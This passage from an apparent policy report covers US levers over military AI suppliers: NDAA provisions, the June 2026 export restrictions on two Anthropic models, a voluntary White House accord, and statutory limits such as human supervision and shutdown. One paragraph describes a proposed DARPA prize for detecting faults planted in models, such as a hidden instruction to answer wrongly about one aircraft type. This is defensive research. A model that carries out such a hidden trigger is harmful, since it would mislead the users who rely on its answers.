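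Congress could make some terms more durable by putting them in the defence authorisation bill. The House committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, and the Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. By mid-October the House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still had only the committee's text to compare from the Senate. Negotiators expected to release a final version in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both committees proposed a system for tracking AI incidents, so that idea has a better chance of surviving than provisions found in only one bill.

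Another House provision, section 803, could make it harder to govern by contract. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that it would limit the use of certain contract clauses for commercial products. The provision is meant to make it easier to sell to the Department, and having fewer clauses would probably attract more suppliers. It would also give officials fewer clauses in which to set safety requirements.

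Oversight may become stricter in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. They have promised to scrutinise Pentagon contracting, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Hearings could expose weak terms, but the Pentagon would still negotiate the contracts.

### The June 2026 export restrictions

Direct regulation can reach much further than a contract. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored access.

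No purchasing clause could have had this effect. Private customers would have kept using the two models even if every federal agency had stopped buying them. Export controls immediately gave the government leverage that purchasing lacks. They apply whether or not a company wants government business, so Anthropic could not avoid them by giving up a contract.

The export restrictions were also imprecise. American customers lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from domestic ones. If a quarter of a model's use came from abroad, shutting it down for everyone would stop three permitted uses for each restricted one. A contract can be much more precise, for example by requiring a specific test before a particular agency uses a model.

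The episode also does not show that regulation makes models safer. Switching a model off prevents harm from its use while it is off, but does not fix a fault. A safety law could instead set a standard that every developer had to meet before releasing a model. Anthropic has warned investors that the government could take similar action again, and a company that cannot predict such an order can do little to prepare for it.

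In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord deals with how the companies run themselves, which GSA's clause hardly touches, but it has no legal force. Agencies could give it some legal force by refusing to buy from a signatory that would not show them the auditor's findings. They would face the same leverage problem, although sharing an existing audit is a small burden for a company.

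### Buying tests instead of promises

The Department could spend more on its own evaluation tools and rely less on suppliers' assurances. It would need only access to the models, even if its contracts made up a small share of each supplier's revenue. The development cost per supplier also falls as the number of suppliers rises. If a set of tests cost a hypothetical $20 million to develop, using it on eight suppliers' models would bring that cost to $2.5 million per supplier, excluding the cost of running the tests.

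VHDL is the best precedent for a small buyer paying for a shared tool, but it helped engineers do their jobs, while a test may only show a developer what is wrong with its model. The Department could also share its benchmarks to try to influence commercial models, but developers can train for a shared benchmark, which makes it less useful for checking compliance. The Department would therefore need to keep a separate set of tests secret.

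### Paying for assurance research

Assurance research is the search for ways to show that a system will behave as intended. DARPA could pay universities and small firms to do it, including some that have no model to sell. But DARPA's Strategic Computing program could not produce reliable computer vision on a timetable, and a plan to prove a frontier model safe by a fixed date might fail for the same reason.

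A prize for tools that test AI models for faults could work, as one did for driverless vehicles, if the task is easy to score. DARPA could plant faults in a set of models, such as a hidden instruction to give wrong answers about one type of aircraft, and reward the team that finds the most with the fewest false alarms. However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the market for testing tools is much smaller than the market for cars.

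Money alone might not produce much more of this research in the short run. If few people can do it, some of the new funding would go to raising their pay, as Goolsbee found for defence scientists and engineers. Paying to train students would take longer but would give the government and the companies more researchers to hire.

### Minimum terms in statute

Congress could also set minimum terms that officials and suppliers cannot negotiate away. The Senate committee's bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to allow human supervision, let operators intervene or shut a system down, and keep records of how it selected targets. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also add detail to the Department's existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition.

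If a contract permits every lawful use, such a law would remove the uses Congress prohibits without anyone having to renegotiate. The Department's main objection to Anthropic's terms was that the supplier was imposing its own policy, and that objection would not apply to a limit set by Congress. This seems a better way to settle the most serious limits than leaving each company to bargain for them. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, so at least one large supplier might welcome such a law.

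The Senate committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The committee's requirement for human judgment would leave the Department more freedom.

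These bills mainly govern what the military does with AI. They would not make a developer secure an unreleased model or test it before using it internally. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that one of the Act's sponsors published a revised outline on 19 November. If Congress passed the Act, developers would have to comply whether or not they sold to the government.
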